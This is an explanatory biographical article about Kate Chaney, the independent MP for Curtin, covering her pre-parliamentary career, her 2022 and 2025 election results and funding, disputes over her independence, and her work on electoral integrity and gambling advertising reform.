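# Kate Chaney: career, election as independent MP for Curtin, and policy positions

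## Education and career before Parliament

Kate Chaney has been the independent member for Curtin, an Australian federal electorate in Perth's western suburbs, since May 2022. Before that, she worked for about two decades as a lawyer, a strategy consultant, a corporate manager and finally a director at a community services organisation. In *An Independent Member for Curtin*, an early biography on her website, Chaney describes herself as Western Australia's first female independent in the House of Representatives, the lower house of the national parliament.

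Chaney first drew national attention by winning Curtin, a seat the Liberal Party, Australia's main centre-right party, had held almost continuously since 1949. She kept the seat in 2025 and has since taken up the regulation of technology. *Kate in the news*, the press page of her website, lists amendments she secured in October 2026 to the government's plan for a digital duty of care, a proposed legal duty on technology companies to anticipate and prevent harm from their products. The next month she was pressing for more openness about government decisions that rely on AI. In *Kate Chaney confirms commitment to Curtin as a Community Independent*, Chaney (2026) said she intended to continue as a community independent, a candidate without a party whom a local volunteer group recruits or backs after asking residents about their priorities.

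### One seat in the House of Representatives

When Chaney entered the House, it had 151 members, each representing one electorate. The party or alliance that commands a majority there forms the government. Labor has governed since May 2022, with the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties in opposition. Members who belong to neither side make up the crossbench. Their votes decide whether a bill passes the House only when the government lacks its own majority, and Labor won a majority in both 2022 and 2025.

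A crossbencher can still question ministers, sit on committees and propose changes to government bills. She can also introduce a private member's bill, a proposed law from a member who is not a minister. Such a bill rarely passes without government support, and it cannot raise a tax or spend public money. But it gives other members a finished legal text to accept or refuse. One of Chaney's bills, which *Kate in the news* lists under November 2025, would stop political parties from collecting people's personal data through postal vote applications.

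Getting into the House as an independent depends heavily on how Australians vote. They number all the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has more than half of the first preferences, officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes and pass each of those ballots to the voter's next choice, and they repeat this until a winner emerges. Australian Electoral Commission's *2025 Federal Election* (2025) gives these first preferences for Curtin:

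| Candidate | Party | First preferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom White | Liberal | 42,436 | 40.28% |
| Kate Chaney | Independent | 33,952 | 32.23% |
| Viktor Ko | Labor | 15,626 | 14.83% |
| Kitty Hemsley | Greens | 8,235 | 7.82% |
| Alexander Ironside | One Nation | 2,731 | 2.59% |
| Fred Mulholland | Legalise Cannabis | 2,368 | 2.25% |

With 105,348 valid votes, the winner needed 52,675. White led Chaney by 8,484 first preferences and would have won under the British system, where the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. In Curtin, the count continued with the elimination of Mulholland, then Ironside, Hemsley and Ko; the gaps between them were too wide for preferences to have changed that order. These four candidates had 28,960 first preferences between them. Chaney needed 18,723 of those ballots, just under 65 per cent, and received at least that many.

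Chaney's working life makes her hard to identify with any one party, which helps an independent in a seat like Curtin. Such a candidate has to finish ahead of Labor and then persuade most Labor and Greens voters to rank her above the Liberal. At her first election, Chaney won 51.26 per cent of the two-candidate-preferred vote, the final count between the last two candidates, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *2022 Federal Election* (2022). She received 53,847 votes to 51,190 for the sitting Liberal member, Celia Hammond.

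### Law, consulting and an airport

Chaney went to school in the electorate, at John XXIII College. According to *About Kate*, the current biography on her website, she then studied arts and law at the University of Western Australia. Business News, a Perth business publication, lists only a Bachelor of Laws from there. The two accounts are compatible, since she says only that she studied arts, not that she earned a degree in it.

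In 1998 she joined the national law firm Blake Dawson Waldron in Sydney, where she advised companies on mergers and commercial agreements. She also advised individuals on credit and debt at Redfern Legal Centre, an inner-city community legal service, though her biographies give no dates for that work. She combined a commercial job with some work for poorer people again later in her career.

Chaney completed a Master of Business Administration at the Australian Graduate School of Management in 2003, then joined Boston Consulting Group, an international strategy consultancy. According to Business News, she worked there in aviation, financial services and the non-profit sector. Chaney says she led projects on commercial problems in Sydney boardrooms and on social issues in remote communities in Cape York, in far north Queensland.

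Her next job was in Perth, as general manager of business development at Westralia Airports Corporation, which runs Perth Airport. Her website biographies and first speech do not mention the job, and the published summaries do not give dates for it. She must have held it between 2003 and 2009, the year she joined Wesfarmers.

### Wesfarmers and its reconciliation plans

Wesfarmers began as a farmers' cooperative in Western Australia and grew into one of the country's largest listed companies. While Chaney worked there, it owned the Coles supermarkets, the Bunnings hardware chain, Kmart, Target and Officeworks, along with insurance, resources and chemicals businesses. Business News reports that she spent six years at the company, which would mean she left in 2015 or soon after.

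Accounts of her work there differ mostly in what they omit. Her own biography mentions reconciliation plans and a sustainability strategy. The Fifth Estate's *Kate Chaney* (2014), a short notice in a sustainability trade publication from when she still worked at the company, gives her job titles and dates. She joined in 2009 as manager of Aboriginal affairs, became general manager of emerging ventures in 2012, and took over sustainability and community partnerships about a year later. Most later summaries leave out the emerging ventures job, which involved looking for investments in fast-growing industries such as technology. It is the only job in her career directly related to the technology industry, and it seems to have lasted about a year.

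A Reconciliation Action Plan (RAP) is an organisation's published set of commitments to improve its relations with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The commitments fall under the headings of relationships, respect and opportunities. Reconciliation Australia, a national non-profit body, runs the scheme. Its *Who has a RAP?* dates the first plans to 2006 and counts more than 3,000 organisations with one. Its *About RAPs* lists the four current types of plan, for organisations at different stages: Reflect (for those still preparing), Innovate, Stretch and Elevate.

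Business News' *Wesfarmers launches reconciliation plan* reported Wesfarmers' first reconciliation plan on 9 November 2009, the year Chaney took up the Aboriginal affairs post. According to Wesfarmers' *First Reconciliation Action Plan*, the company wrote it in consultation with Reconciliation Australia and with advice from local Aboriginal leaders, partly to coordinate work its divisions had been doing separately for years. Wesfarmers then launched a new plan every year on the eve of its annual general meeting, which is why Chaney speaks of "plans".

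Wesfarmers' *2013 Reconciliation Action Plan* lists someone responsible, a date and a target for each action. Under "relationships", the company undertook to lend skilled staff to Aboriginal organisations, with a target of 25 one-month secondments by December 2013. Under "opportunities", each division was to have its own goal for Aboriginal employment by November 2013.

The early results were modest. Wesfarmers (2010) first surveyed its own workforce, and about 0.8 per cent of respondents identified as Aboriginal, compared with an estimated 2 per cent of working-age Australians. The figure was rough because divisions ran the survey differently and response rates varied. That year the company sent 11 employees to Aboriginal organisations in the East Kimberley, in the far north of Western Australia, for five weeks each. By 2012 it had sent 53 in total. The number of employees who identified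 as Aboriginal rose 15 per cent, from 1,012 in June 2011 to 1,164 in June 2012, but this was still only about 0.6 per cent of a workforce of 200,000.

Wesfarmers also reported some shortfalls. Its *Reconciliation Action Plan* for 2011 said that some divisions were less able to carry out their Aboriginal strategies because they had put fewer resources into them. The working group that oversaw the plan was supposed to meet at least quarterly in 2012 but met twice. The plan for 2013 lowered the target to two meetings a year.

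It is hard to say how much of this was Chaney's doing. She says she developed the plans, as one would expect of the manager of Aboriginal affairs. But the company's reports do not name her, and they describe largely separate businesses in which store managers and human resources teams did much of the hiring. She had also changed jobs by the time some of the 2012 results came in. The reports do show what the work involved. Head office could provide contacts, advice and a forum for comparing notes, but each division had its own strategy and methods, and somebody had to win their cooperation.

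Less is documented about her sustainability role. Wesfarmers (2015) names her as sustainability manager and press contact for that year's sustainability report. The company said that Coles had hired another 500 Indigenous employees, that direct and indirect community contributions had passed $100 million for the first time, and that the emissions intensity of the business had fallen by 37 per cent over five years. Emissions intensity measures greenhouse gas output relative to the size of the business, so a growing company's total emissions can fall by much less than its emissions intensity. These are group-wide results, which the release does not attribute to any individual.

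### Anglicare WA

In 2017 Chaney left the corporate world for Anglicare WA, a community services organisation in Western Australia, and she worked there until the 2022 campaign. A podcast biography on Buzzsprout gives her title as Director of Innovation and Strategy, which Anglicare WA has also used for a later holder of the post. Chaney says she managed strategy and innovation and worked with government on designing services.

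Anglicare WA's Home Stretch trial, which dates from those years, gives an idea of what designing a service with government involves. In February 2019 the state's Minister for Communities, Simone McGurk, appointed the organisation to lead the trial, which was for young people who age out of foster care at 18. Anglicare WA (2021) described two years of work on a model of extended support with young people who had left care, foster carers, families, other service providers and the state government. By July 2021 the organisation considered the model ready for every care leaver in Perth. Chaney's own accounts do not mention Home Stretch, so it is better evidence of the setting she worked in than of her own work.

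### A Liberal family, and a business one

Chaney comes from a well-known Western Australian family, which is both an advantage and a drawback for an independent politician. Five of her relatives have sat in Australian parliaments. Her grandfather Fred Chaney came from a Labor family, became a Liberal and served as a minister under Robert Menzies, the party's founder. Two uncles, the younger Fred Chaney and Ross McLean, sat in the federal parliament as Liberals between the 1970s and the 1990s. On her mother's side, Hubert Parker and his father Henry sat in the state parliament, and Henry ran unsuccessfully in 1905 as leader of a short-lived Independent Party.

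The younger Fred Chaney, who publicly supported her in 2022, also has a link to her work at Wesfarmers. He was the first co-chair of Reconciliation Australia and served on its board for 15 years, according to *Hon Fred Chaney AO*, a profile by the mining institute AusIMM.

Her father, Michael Chaney, made his career at Wesfarmers. He joined in 1983 and became managing director in July 1992, according to a University of Western Australia profile. Wesfarmers' *Michael Chaney AO* dates his return to the board to June 2015 and his chairmanship to that November. His daughter's six years there fell almost entirely between his time as managing director and his return, with an overlap of some months at most. Richard Goyder was managing director while she worked on the reconciliation plans, though people at the company would almost certainly have known her family name. In August 2025, Business News'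 *Ken MacKenzie to chair Wesfarmers next year* reported that the company had chosen her father's successor.

### What she says the work taught her

Chaney gave her fullest account of this background in her first speech to the House, on 28 July 2022 (*Kate Chaney First Speech 28 July 2022*; Chaney, 2022). She went through her jobs in a few sentences and concluded that "there is rarely a black-and-white answer", that consultation can always improve a solution, and that no single way of thinking is the right one. She said the jobs had shown her different approaches to complex problems, how to build consensus, how deep some people's disadvantage goes, and how hard it is to build support systems that reduce it.

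She gave no example of consultation changing her mind, and the passage now appears almost word for word in her website biography, so it can only be treated as her own view of herself. Wesfarmers reported something loosely similar in 2011, when it found that cultural awareness training worked better when tailored to a particular workplace than when everyone took the same course. The summary of a 2024 interview in Kate Chaney (2024), a page on her website, also traces her belief in empowering communities to her time in Aboriginal affairs.

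Drawing on these lessons, she wanted members to treat Parliament as "a policy workshop not a gladiatorial battleground", to take good ideas from any side, and to be free to change their minds on new evidence without being accused of flip-flopping. She also wanted them to think much further ahead than the electoral cycle allows, and named two Noongar elders, Carol Innes and Colleen Hayward, as people they could learn this from. The Noongar are the Aboriginal people of the state's south-west.

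She was more guarded about her family. She acknowledged that her opportunities were unfair, adding that "good fortune is not merit", and warned against fitting one's influences into a neat story after the fact. She said she had never felt drawn to either major party, though she had been a Labor member in 2021. She then quoted Menzies on social justice and the distribution of wealth, and wondered whether she might have joined his party.

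She also asked herself what "one voice in 151" could achieve. She answered with an idea from the judge Hal Wootten, passed on by her uncle Fred, that people give the world "little nudges" and enough of them together can affect where it goes. She promised to use her own nudges in line with her values and those of Curtin, and always to vote with her conscience.

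## The campaigns for Curtin and the dispute over her independence

Curtin is named after John Curtin, a wartime Labor prime minister, but Labor has never won it. The electorate lies between the Indian Ocean and the Swan River and includes Perth's most affluent suburbs. Its median family income is more than $3,200 a week, about $1,000 above the state average, according to Lane's *Curtin electorate guide*. Paul Hasluck, later governor-general, won the seat for the Liberals at its first election in 1949 and was unopposed in 1955. Julie Bishop held it from 1998 to 2019, and The Tally Room notes that she was also the party's deputy leader for eleven of those years. Her successor, Celia Hammond, won 54 per cent of first preferences in 2019, enough to win without preferences from other candidates.

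Before 2022, Allan Rocher was the only member for Curtin to sit outside the Liberal Party. He had held the seat since 1981 but lost the party's endorsement and sat as an independent from August 1995. At the 1996 election he won 29.4 per cent of first preferences to 39.2 for the Liberal, Ken Court, then overtook Court on preferences and finished with 57 per cent. Two years later he came third, behind Labor, and Bishop won the seat. Chaney's first-preference share in 2022 was almost the same as Rocher's in 1996, although he had been the member for 15 years and she had never held office.

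### Curtin Independent and the 2022 campaign

Curtin Independent, the volunteer group that backed Chaney, says it set out in October 2021 to listen to the community and find an independent candidate. It went public in December, naming Anthony Maslin as a community spokesperson. It announced Chaney as its candidate on 27 January 2022, though the press releases on its website are dated 28 January. The group answers "Not really" when asked whether it has a manifesto, and says it wants constituents at the centre of politics instead of party contests. No party chose Chaney, but it is unclear how many residents had a say, because the group's media page records its endorsement of her but not how it chose her or whom else it considered.

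Chaney had less than four months to campaign. *Name recognition*, an analysis by RMIT University's fact-checking unit, FactLab, reports that 780 volunteers knocked on doors for her. It also found that she spent between $30,800 and $40,380 on Facebook advertising in the last six weeks, at least nine times as much as Hammond. On Google, the Western Australian Liberals spent $165,300, while Climate 200, a fund that pools donations for independent candidates who support stronger climate action and political integrity, spent $33,000. Both organisations were also campaigning in other seats, so the Google figures are weak evidence of spending in Curtin.

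Her uncle Fred Chaney, a former Liberal deputy leader, wrote in the Sydney Morning Herald on 4 May that his old party "has lost its way" and that he would vote for his niece. Google searches for her name were higher that day than on any other before the last two days of the campaign. The related search that rose most was "Kate Chaney father". RMIT FactLab concluded that the family name helped to attract disaffected Liberals. That is plausible, but searches and Facebook reactions measure curiosity, and many searchers may have lived outside Curtin.

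### How preferences decided the 2022 result

Hammond led on first preferences by 43,408 votes to 30,942, or 41.33 per cent to 29.46. Labor's Yannick Spencer had 13.95 per cent and Cameron Pidgeon of the Greens 10.37. Four minor candidates shared the remaining 5,144 votes. The Australian Electoral Commission publishes each step of the count:

1. Officials excluded the four minor candidates one after another. Their ballots split almost evenly, and Hammond's lead widened slightly, to 12,677.
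2. Pidgeon went out next, with 11,385 ballots. Chaney received 5,978 of them, Spencer 4,537 and Hammond 870, which cut Hammond's lead to 7,569.
3. Spencer was last to go, with 19,684 ballots. Chaney received 14,955 and Hammond 4,729, and Chaney won by 2,657 votes.

The count was slow because postal votes arrive late. In Curtin they favoured the Liberals, with Hammond winning 55 per cent of them, while Chaney won almost 53 per cent of ordinary votes. The Poll Bludger's *Late counting* (2022) recorded five days after the election that Hammond had conceded only after a late batch of postal votes narrowly favoured Chaney.

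Compared with 2019, the Liberal share of first preferences fell by 12.7 percentage points, the Greens' by 4.9 and Labor's by 4.6. Former Liberal voters were probably the largest group among Chaney's supporters, though these are net changes and don't show how individual voters switched. She also drew heavily on people who had voted for the left.

The commission's separate count between the Liberal and Labor candidates shows that Hammond would have beaten Spencer by 58,401 votes to 46,636. Against Chaney, she had only 51,190. At least 7,211 people must therefore have ranked Chaney above Hammond and Hammond above Labor, and Chaney would have lost without them.

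### The 2025 contest with Tom White

Chaney did not confirm that she would run again until after the Liberals had chosen Tom White, according to Community News' *Independent Kate Chaney announces plan to run for Curtin again*. By then she was just over halfway through her term, and constituents and colleagues had been asking about her plans.

New boundaries reduced the electorate from 98 to 92 square kilometres but barely changed Chaney's margin. The Australian Electoral Commission estimated that she would have won 51.32 per cent of the two-candidate-preferred vote in 2022 on the new boundaries, compared with the 51.26 per cent she actually won.

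Both sides raised large sums. Jervis-Bardy reported in *Federal Election* that wealthy donors who had deserted the Liberals in 2022 were returning and that White was on track to raise a seven-figure sum. Climate 200 had by then put almost $90,000 into Chaney's new campaign. ABC News reported on 1 May 2025, two days before the election, that Chaney had received more than $900,000 in the previous four months. White told the broadcaster that an opponent spending "well over seven figures" created an obligation to respond. These figures mix money raised with money spent and cover different periods, so they do not show which side spent more.

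White led by eight points on first preferences, and by 9,253 votes after officials excluded the Legalise Cannabis and One Nation candidates. Greens preferences cut the lead to 4,931 votes, and Labor preferences then put Chaney ahead. She won by 56,118 votes to 49,230, or 53.27 per cent to 46.73, a swing to her of almost two points.

The table shows where her final votes came from in each election. Each percentage is the share of a party's first-preference voters who ranked her above the Liberal candidate.

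| First preference | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney | 30,942 | 33,952 |
| Labor | 11,170 (76%) | 12,261 (78%) |
| Greens | 9,175 (84%) | 7,444 (90%) |
| Other candidates | 2,560 (50%) | 2,461 (48%) |
| Final total | 53,847 | 56,118 |

Chaney gained almost eight points at the Churchlands polling place and more than eight at Wembley Central, but lost up to two points in Cottesloe, Mosman Park, Claremont and Peppermint Grove, among the wealthiest parts of the seat. White won 57 per cent at the Claremont early voting centre, where 13,771 people voted. But he barely won the postal vote, which had been one of Hammond's strengths.

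Labor would again have lost a head-to-head contest with the Liberals, this time by 54,949 votes to 50,399. At least 5,719 voters ranked Chaney above White and White above Labor, and she again needed their votes to win.

### Climate 200's money

Chaney and her critics use the word "independent" differently. For her, it means that no party can tell her how to vote. In *Are you doing preference deals with other parties?*, a page of campaign answers on her website, she promised to decide on each new law separately and said she worked for voters, "not for a political party or its donors". Her critics ask who paid for her campaigns and which side benefits when she wins. The press calls her a teal independent, a label for independents, many funded by Climate 200, who won or contested formerly safe Liberal seats from 2022.

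On the eve of the 2022 election, the press underestimated Climate 200's contribution, putting it at $350,000 of a campaign worth almost $1 million. Shortly after the vote, RMIT FactLab found that the donations page on Chaney's website listed $450,000 from the fund between 14 February and 9 May. Her official return later showed $780,000, according to Business News' *Chaney details $1.3m funding haul*.

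Donated services may explain part of the gap. Chaney's website eventually listed $975,000 in cash, $300,000 in services and another $50,000 from Climate 200 that the campaign returned. If Climate 200 provided most of the services, that would explain most of the difference between the two later figures. Either way, Climate 200 supplied well over half of what she raised.

The return also supports part of her case. It lists 653 donors, and the campaign spent about $970,000. RMIT FactLab put community donations at $455,753, Chaney's own at $12,500 and her family's at $39,475. Tony Fairweather is one of the few people the return lists as large donors, and the same name appears on Curtin Independent's website as the person authorising it. But Business News found only one Western Australian donor in Climate 200's disclosures, a man who had given $20,000 in all.

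Chaney's campaign funding is difficult to compare with Hammond's because disclosure worked differently in practice for independents and party candidates. Candidates had to report their total donations and spending, and name anyone who gave more than $14,500. But the Australian Electoral Commission's *2022 federal election financial disclosure returns published today* (2022) explains that a party's candidate could lodge a nil return and leave the details to the party's annual return. An independent's dependence on one large donor is therefore easier to see than a Liberal's dependence on party funds.

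The donation figures are not evidence that Climate 200 told Chaney how to vote. The fund backs candidates who already share its aims, and it cannot expel them or withdraw endorsement as a party can. However, it can decline to fund her next campaign, and replacing more than half of her budget would be hard. Climate 200 says it supported her from 2022 to 2025. Her claim to be free of party discipline is better supported than any suggestion that ordinary residents financed her campaigns.

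### Labor, the Greens and her votes

Chaney's membership of the Labor Party in 2021 is hard to reconcile with the claim in her first speech that she had never felt drawn to either major party. A 2022 Women's Agenda profile reports her saying that she had voted for a range of parties and was turned off by the politics of the major ones. That would fit someone who joined Labor and then changed her mind, but it does not explain why she joined. Her membership undermines the picture of a lifelong outsider, but it is weak evidence of what she has done since 2022, especially given how many Liberal relatives she has.

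The charge that she is close to Labor came up again in the last week of the 2025 campaign. Harvey (2025), in *Federal election 2025*, reported that Labor's candidate, a local doctor, Viktor Ko, had distributed pamphlets near Chaney's home. The pamphlets accused her of reversing her position on the ban on live sheep exports and on the North West Shelf gas project, and of refusing to say whom she would support in a hung parliament, where no party has a majority. Ko's campaign manager then told a group of party members that Ko was ignoring instructions and working against the party's interests. One Labor strategist said the party had expected him to "play dead" against her.

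Michaelia Cash, a Liberal senator, concluded that "a vote for Kate Chaney is a vote for Labor" and demanded that Chaney disclose any deals. Chaney called the story "manufactured nonsense" and said she had no arrangement with Labor or any other party. A senior Labor source also denied that there was an agreement.

Harvey described a "secret arrangement", but the leaked messages quoted in the article contain only complaints about Ko's conduct and mention neither Chaney nor White. The article also said, without naming a source, that Ko had angered Labor by refusing to attack only White. If so, Labor had good reason to want this even without a deal, because it could not win Curtin itself and every seat the Liberals failed to regain made a Coalition government less likely. Cash's point about the hung parliament was fairer, since Ko made the same complaint from the other side in a pamphlet. An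 independent who refuses to name a preferred government in advance keeps her bargaining power, but leaves voters with some uncertainty about one of the most important choices she could make.

In 2022 the Greens advised their supporters to rank Chaney second. Greens voters helped elect her, but when officials distributed Pidgeon's ballots, barely half went to Chaney and most of the rest went to Labor. Even allowing for ballots that had reached Pidgeon from minor candidates, at least 45 per cent of Greens voters must have ignored the recommendation. It could have decided the election only by persuading about 1,330 people who would otherwise have ranked Hammond above Chaney. At both elections, Chaney received more votes from Labor voters than from Greens voters.

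Chaney had a more direct link to the Greens through Chilla Bulbeck, a co-convener of the party in Western Australia. Harvey reported that Bulbeck had donated to Chaney's campaign and contributed to her *Net Zero Plan for Curtin*, published in February 2024. Chaney's own public list of donors included Bulbeck. This is evidence of some shared views on climate policy, and that at least one Greens official wanted Chaney to win.

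The better test of independence would be how often she votes with each party in the House, compared with other crossbenchers. *Kate Chaney (Curtin)*, a scorecard from the Australian Youth Climate Coalition (AYCC), a campaign group, provides only a small part of that comparison. It found that she had consistently voted against investment in fossil fuels, but gave her a B rather than the top mark because she would not commit to ending new gas projects. On gas, then, she differed from the climate movement that had helped to fund her. But the scorecard covers only one subject and measures her record against the group's own goals, so it cannot show whether she leans towards Labor overall.

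### Staying out of Community Strong Australia

In 2026 the question of Chaney's independence arose from her own side of politics, when two Sydney teals, Zali Steggall and Allegra Spender, launched the party Community Strong Australia on 25 June. According to North Sydney Sun (2026), the party had applied for registration, which it expected by October, and planned to contest both houses of Parliament. It had no leader. Michael West Media's *‘Crossroads’: Teal MPs form new political party* (2026) reported that members would develop policy together but keep a free vote.

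In May, a month before the launch of Steggall and Spender's party, Chaney said that the Liberals were moving further to the right and that she wanted to work more closely with other crossbenchers on policy, but that "right now" this did not require a party. On the day of the launch, in *Chaney wishes crossbench colleagues success on the launch of new political party* (2026), she welcomed another option for voters disillusioned with the major parties. She also told the Perth radio station 6PR that the party had asked her to join and that she had declined. 6PR's *Kate Chaney declines new party* (2026) reports that she wanted to be free to vote on the substance of an issue instead of on alliances.

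That reason alone does not explain much, because the new party promised its members a free vote. Her other reason was practical. In *Chaney turns down new party* (2026), a summary on her website, Chaney said she could see no immediate benefit for her community or her policy agenda, and would rather concentrate on policy than on parties.

New electoral laws gave Chaney a reason to join the party. They cap an independent candidate's campaign spending at $800,000, about $170,000 less than she spent in 2022, while a party can also draw on a national budget of up to $90 million. She accepted that the changes would make it harder for independents to win. Among other crossbenchers, Monique Ryan, Helen Haines and Andrew Wilkie ruled out joining, while Sophie Scamps and Nicolette Boele were considering it. Australian Herald's *Teals Steggall and Spender launch new Community Strong Australia party*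 included Chaney among those who had ruled it out, but she was more cautious when asked whether she might join before the next election. She said politicians got into trouble by promising never to do things, and that she had never expected to be in politics at all.

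## Work in Parliament on integrity, gambling, climate and the economy

In her first term, Chaney sat on the House committee on social policy and legal affairs, the joint committee on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander affairs, and the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, which reviews the conduct of each federal election. In *Fair and Transparent Elections Bill*, a page on her website, she says she was the first lower-house independent to serve on the electoral committee.

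In her second term, Chaney has served on the social policy committee and a House education committee. The education committee's rules date from July 2025 and give the crossbench one of its ten seats, according to Parliament of Australia's *Role of the Committee*. By March 2026 another independent, Monique Ryan, was on the electoral matters committee. In August 2026 Chaney helped initiate a joint select committee on AI, a temporary inquiry by members of both houses.

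Committee members can question experts and agree on recommendations across party lines, but ministers are free to ignore the result. In a joint statement, *Committee reports pile up*, Chaney, Pocock and other independents counted 130 reports that were overdue for a government response. About 50 came from House and joint committees and more than 80 from the Senate. The independents wanted the government to publish its progress on every recommendation, as Britain does.

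Chaney supported the Indigenous Voice to Parliament, a body that would have advised Parliament and the government on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. She campaigned for a Yes vote and rejected then Liberal leader Peter Dutton's complaint that the proposal lacked detail. Opponents also argued that the constitution should not give one group of citizens a separate body. On 14 October 2023, about 60 per cent of Australian voters, and 63 per cent in Western Australia, voted No.

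### Donations and political advertising

The electoral matters committee heard more than 40 hours of evidence about the 2022 election, which Chaney used to write her first private member's bill, the Electoral Legislation Amendment (Restoring Trust) Bill 2023. She introduced it on 7 August 2023. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Restoring Trust Bill unveiled* (2023) reported that the bill proposed thirteen changes and that charities welcomed it.

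Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Restoring Trust) Bill 2023* (2023) records that the bill was removed from the list of House business on 19 March 2024. Six days later, Chaney introduced a second version, which dropped a plan to end political parties' exemptions from privacy and spam laws and added a cap on large donations. According to Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Fair and Transparent Elections) Bill 2024* (2024), this version left the list on 19 November 2024. Neither bill got beyond the opening of its second-reading debate.

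Chaney argued that voters should know who is paying for a campaign before they vote, and that large donors should not be able to buy influence. In February 2025, Labor and the Coalition passed a funding law of their own. It shared some of her aims but set very different limits:

| Rule | Chaney's 2024 bill | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Donations a recipient must disclose | Above $1,000 | Above $5,000 |
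| Time allowed for disclosure | 7 days | Monthly, and faster near an election |
| Donation cap | About $1.5 million per donor over an election cycle, across all recipients | $50,000 a year from a donor to each recipient |
| Spending cap | None | $800,000 for a candidate in one seat, $90 million for a party nationally |
| Donors newly banned | Tobacco, fossil fuel, gambling and liquor businesses, and large government contractors | None of these |
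| Misleading political advertising | Banned | No ban |

Chaney (2024) set out her reasons for the bill in *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Fair and Transparent Elections) Bill 2024 Explanatory Memorandum*, when the disclosure threshold was $16,300. She cited an analysis by the Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank, which found that almost 90 per cent of the major parties' private income in 2020–21 fell below the threshold or went into a catch-all category called "other receipts". Her bill would have divided that category into fundraising events, investments, membership fees, loans and other types of income. It would also have counted tickets to fundraising dinners and business forums as donations.

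Her donation cap, set at 2 per cent of the public funding paid out at the previous election, was loose. It would have stopped a billionaire from bankrolling a national campaign but still allowed very large gifts. The $780,000 that Climate 200 gave her in 2022 was below the cap, although the cap would also have counted Climate 200's gifts to other candidates. The industry bans are also open to objection because they would have stopped a gas company from donating but not a renewable energy investor, which would have suited candidates with Chaney's views on climate. She argued that the listed industries profit from social harm and donate to obtain favourable policy.

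Independents objected mainly to the 2025 law's spending caps, because a party can use its national budget to advertise its name and leader in a marginal seat. The law also raised public funding to about $5 per first-preference vote. At that rate, Chaney's 33,952 votes in 2025 would earn her about $170,000, but she would have to raise money for a first campaign before receiving any of it. Chaney had already warned in her memorandum that public funding helps established parties keep their position.

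The major parties' best argument for the law is that caps curb the influence of money more directly than disclosure does. A $50,000 limit makes it much harder for one donor to supply most of a candidate's budget. It also affects independents with a few large backers most, so it can both reduce dependence on wealthy donors and protect sitting members from challengers.

Chaney's bill would have eased some of the disadvantages that independents face. A candidate with written nominations from 100 local voters could have registered a campaign entity and gained the same access to the electoral roll as a party. Government advertising would have stopped two years after each election, except in cases such as emergencies. Grattan had found that daily spending on such advertising roughly doubled in the three months before an election.

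Another part of the bill dealt with postal votes, which rose from 8.3 per cent of the total in 2019 to 14.3 per cent in 2022. Parties send voters application forms and ask them to return these to the party, which can keep the personal details before passing the forms on. Chaney wanted voters to deal only with the Australian Electoral Commission, and she returned to the subject in a separate bill in November 2025.

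Chaney worked with Zali Steggall against misleading political advertising and copied Steggall's 2022 proposal into her own bill. Mumbrella's *New bill tabled to bring ‘much-needed accountability’ to political advertising* (2023) reported that Steggall had introduced a newer version, the Commonwealth Electoral Amendment (Voter Protections in Political Advertising) Bill 2023. Chaney's website has a video about it, dated 13 November 2023. Steggall's 2023 bill did not become law. Labor introduced its own bill on the subject a year later but never brought it to a vote.

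Any such law requires someone to rule on what is true in the middle of a campaign. A wrong ruling could silence a legitimate claim, and even a correct one could damage public trust in the official who made it. South Australia has banned inaccurate and misleading election advertising since the 1980s, so these risks are manageable, at least in a single state.

### Online gambling

Chaney was a member of the House of Representatives Standing Committee on Social Policy and Legal Affairs when it investigated online gambling under its chair, the Labor MP Peta Murphy. The committee's report, *You win some, you lose more*, usually called the Murphy report, came out in June 2023. It treated gambling as a public health problem and made 31 recommendations, including a national regulator, new warning labels and identity checks for online gamblers.

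Recommendation 26 became the main point of dispute. The committee wanted to phase out all online gambling advertising over three years and immediately ban inducements, the bonuses and special offers that betting companies use to attract or keep customers. Its members agreed across party lines. Murphy died that December.

The government took almost three years to respond. In Parliament, Chaney asked the then communications minister, Michelle Rowland, whether broadcasters, sports codes and gambling companies had persuaded the government to weaken its plans. According to the Australian Government's *Question Time response*, Rowland said the existing situation was "untenable" and the need for action was clear. In late 2025, Chaney helped launch a parliamentary friendship group on the subject with the Alliance for Gambling Reform, a campaign organisation.

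In March 2026 she introduced her Stop the Gambling Ads bill, which David Pocock's *Independents mark 1000 days of government inaction on gambling reform* describes as putting Recommendation 26 into law. The bill covered advertising on television, streaming and social media and around sports grounds, but would have kept betting legal. Neither major party supported it.

The government announced its own package on 2 April and tabled its formal response to the Murphy report on 12 May, the day of the federal budget. Chaney accused it of hiding the response. She also complained that advocates got 45 minutes to discuss the draft law and 24 hours to comment in writing. The government needed support in the Senate, so it reached a deal with the Coalition. The Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 passed the House on 18 August and the Senate on 19 August, according to Senet's *Australia's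 gambling advertising reforms* (2026). Pandey's *David Pocock accuses Labor of claiming victory for doing the ‘bare minimum’* (2026) reports a House vote of 103 to 14.

The law restricts advertising by time, place and audience:

- Television may carry up to three betting ads an hour between 5 am and 8.30 pm, and none during live sport in those hours.
- Radio stations may not run them at school drop-off and pick-up times.
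- Online platforms may show them only to logged-in adults who have not opted out.
- Betting companies may not advertise in sports venues or on uniforms, or use athletes and celebrities.
- Companies may not market inducements directly to new customers for their first 14 days, or to anyone they have identified as at risk.

According to The Daily Aus' *Government's changes to gambling ads pass Parliament* (2026), the changes are expected to start on 1 January 2027. The Coalition obtained a longer ban around live sport, which now starts 15 minutes before play instead of five, and a ban on betting companies paying staff commissions based on how much customers gamble. Two Coalition members still voted against the bill, including the Liberal Andrew Wallace, who objected to letting gambling companies decide which of their customers were at risk.

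Labor defended the law as a compromise. In the speech *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026*, Labor MP Byrnes (2026) said that people should be able to bet safely while the law protected those at risk. That is a weak reply to Chaney, whose bill would not have stopped anyone from betting. Better arguments against a full ban are that broadcasters and sports would lose income, and that licensed companies would find it harder to keep customers away from illegal sites.

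Kate Chaney (2026) replied in June that "partial bans, like the Government's proposal, do not work". The law has not started, so it is too early to say that it does not work, but there are good reasons to doubt it. It allows three ads an hour from 5 am to 8.30 pm, or as many as 46 a day on one channel. Grattan Institute's *Submission on the Gambling Reform Bill 2026* (2026) also called for a full advertising ban, but with inducements banned first because they are especially risky for people already in difficulty.

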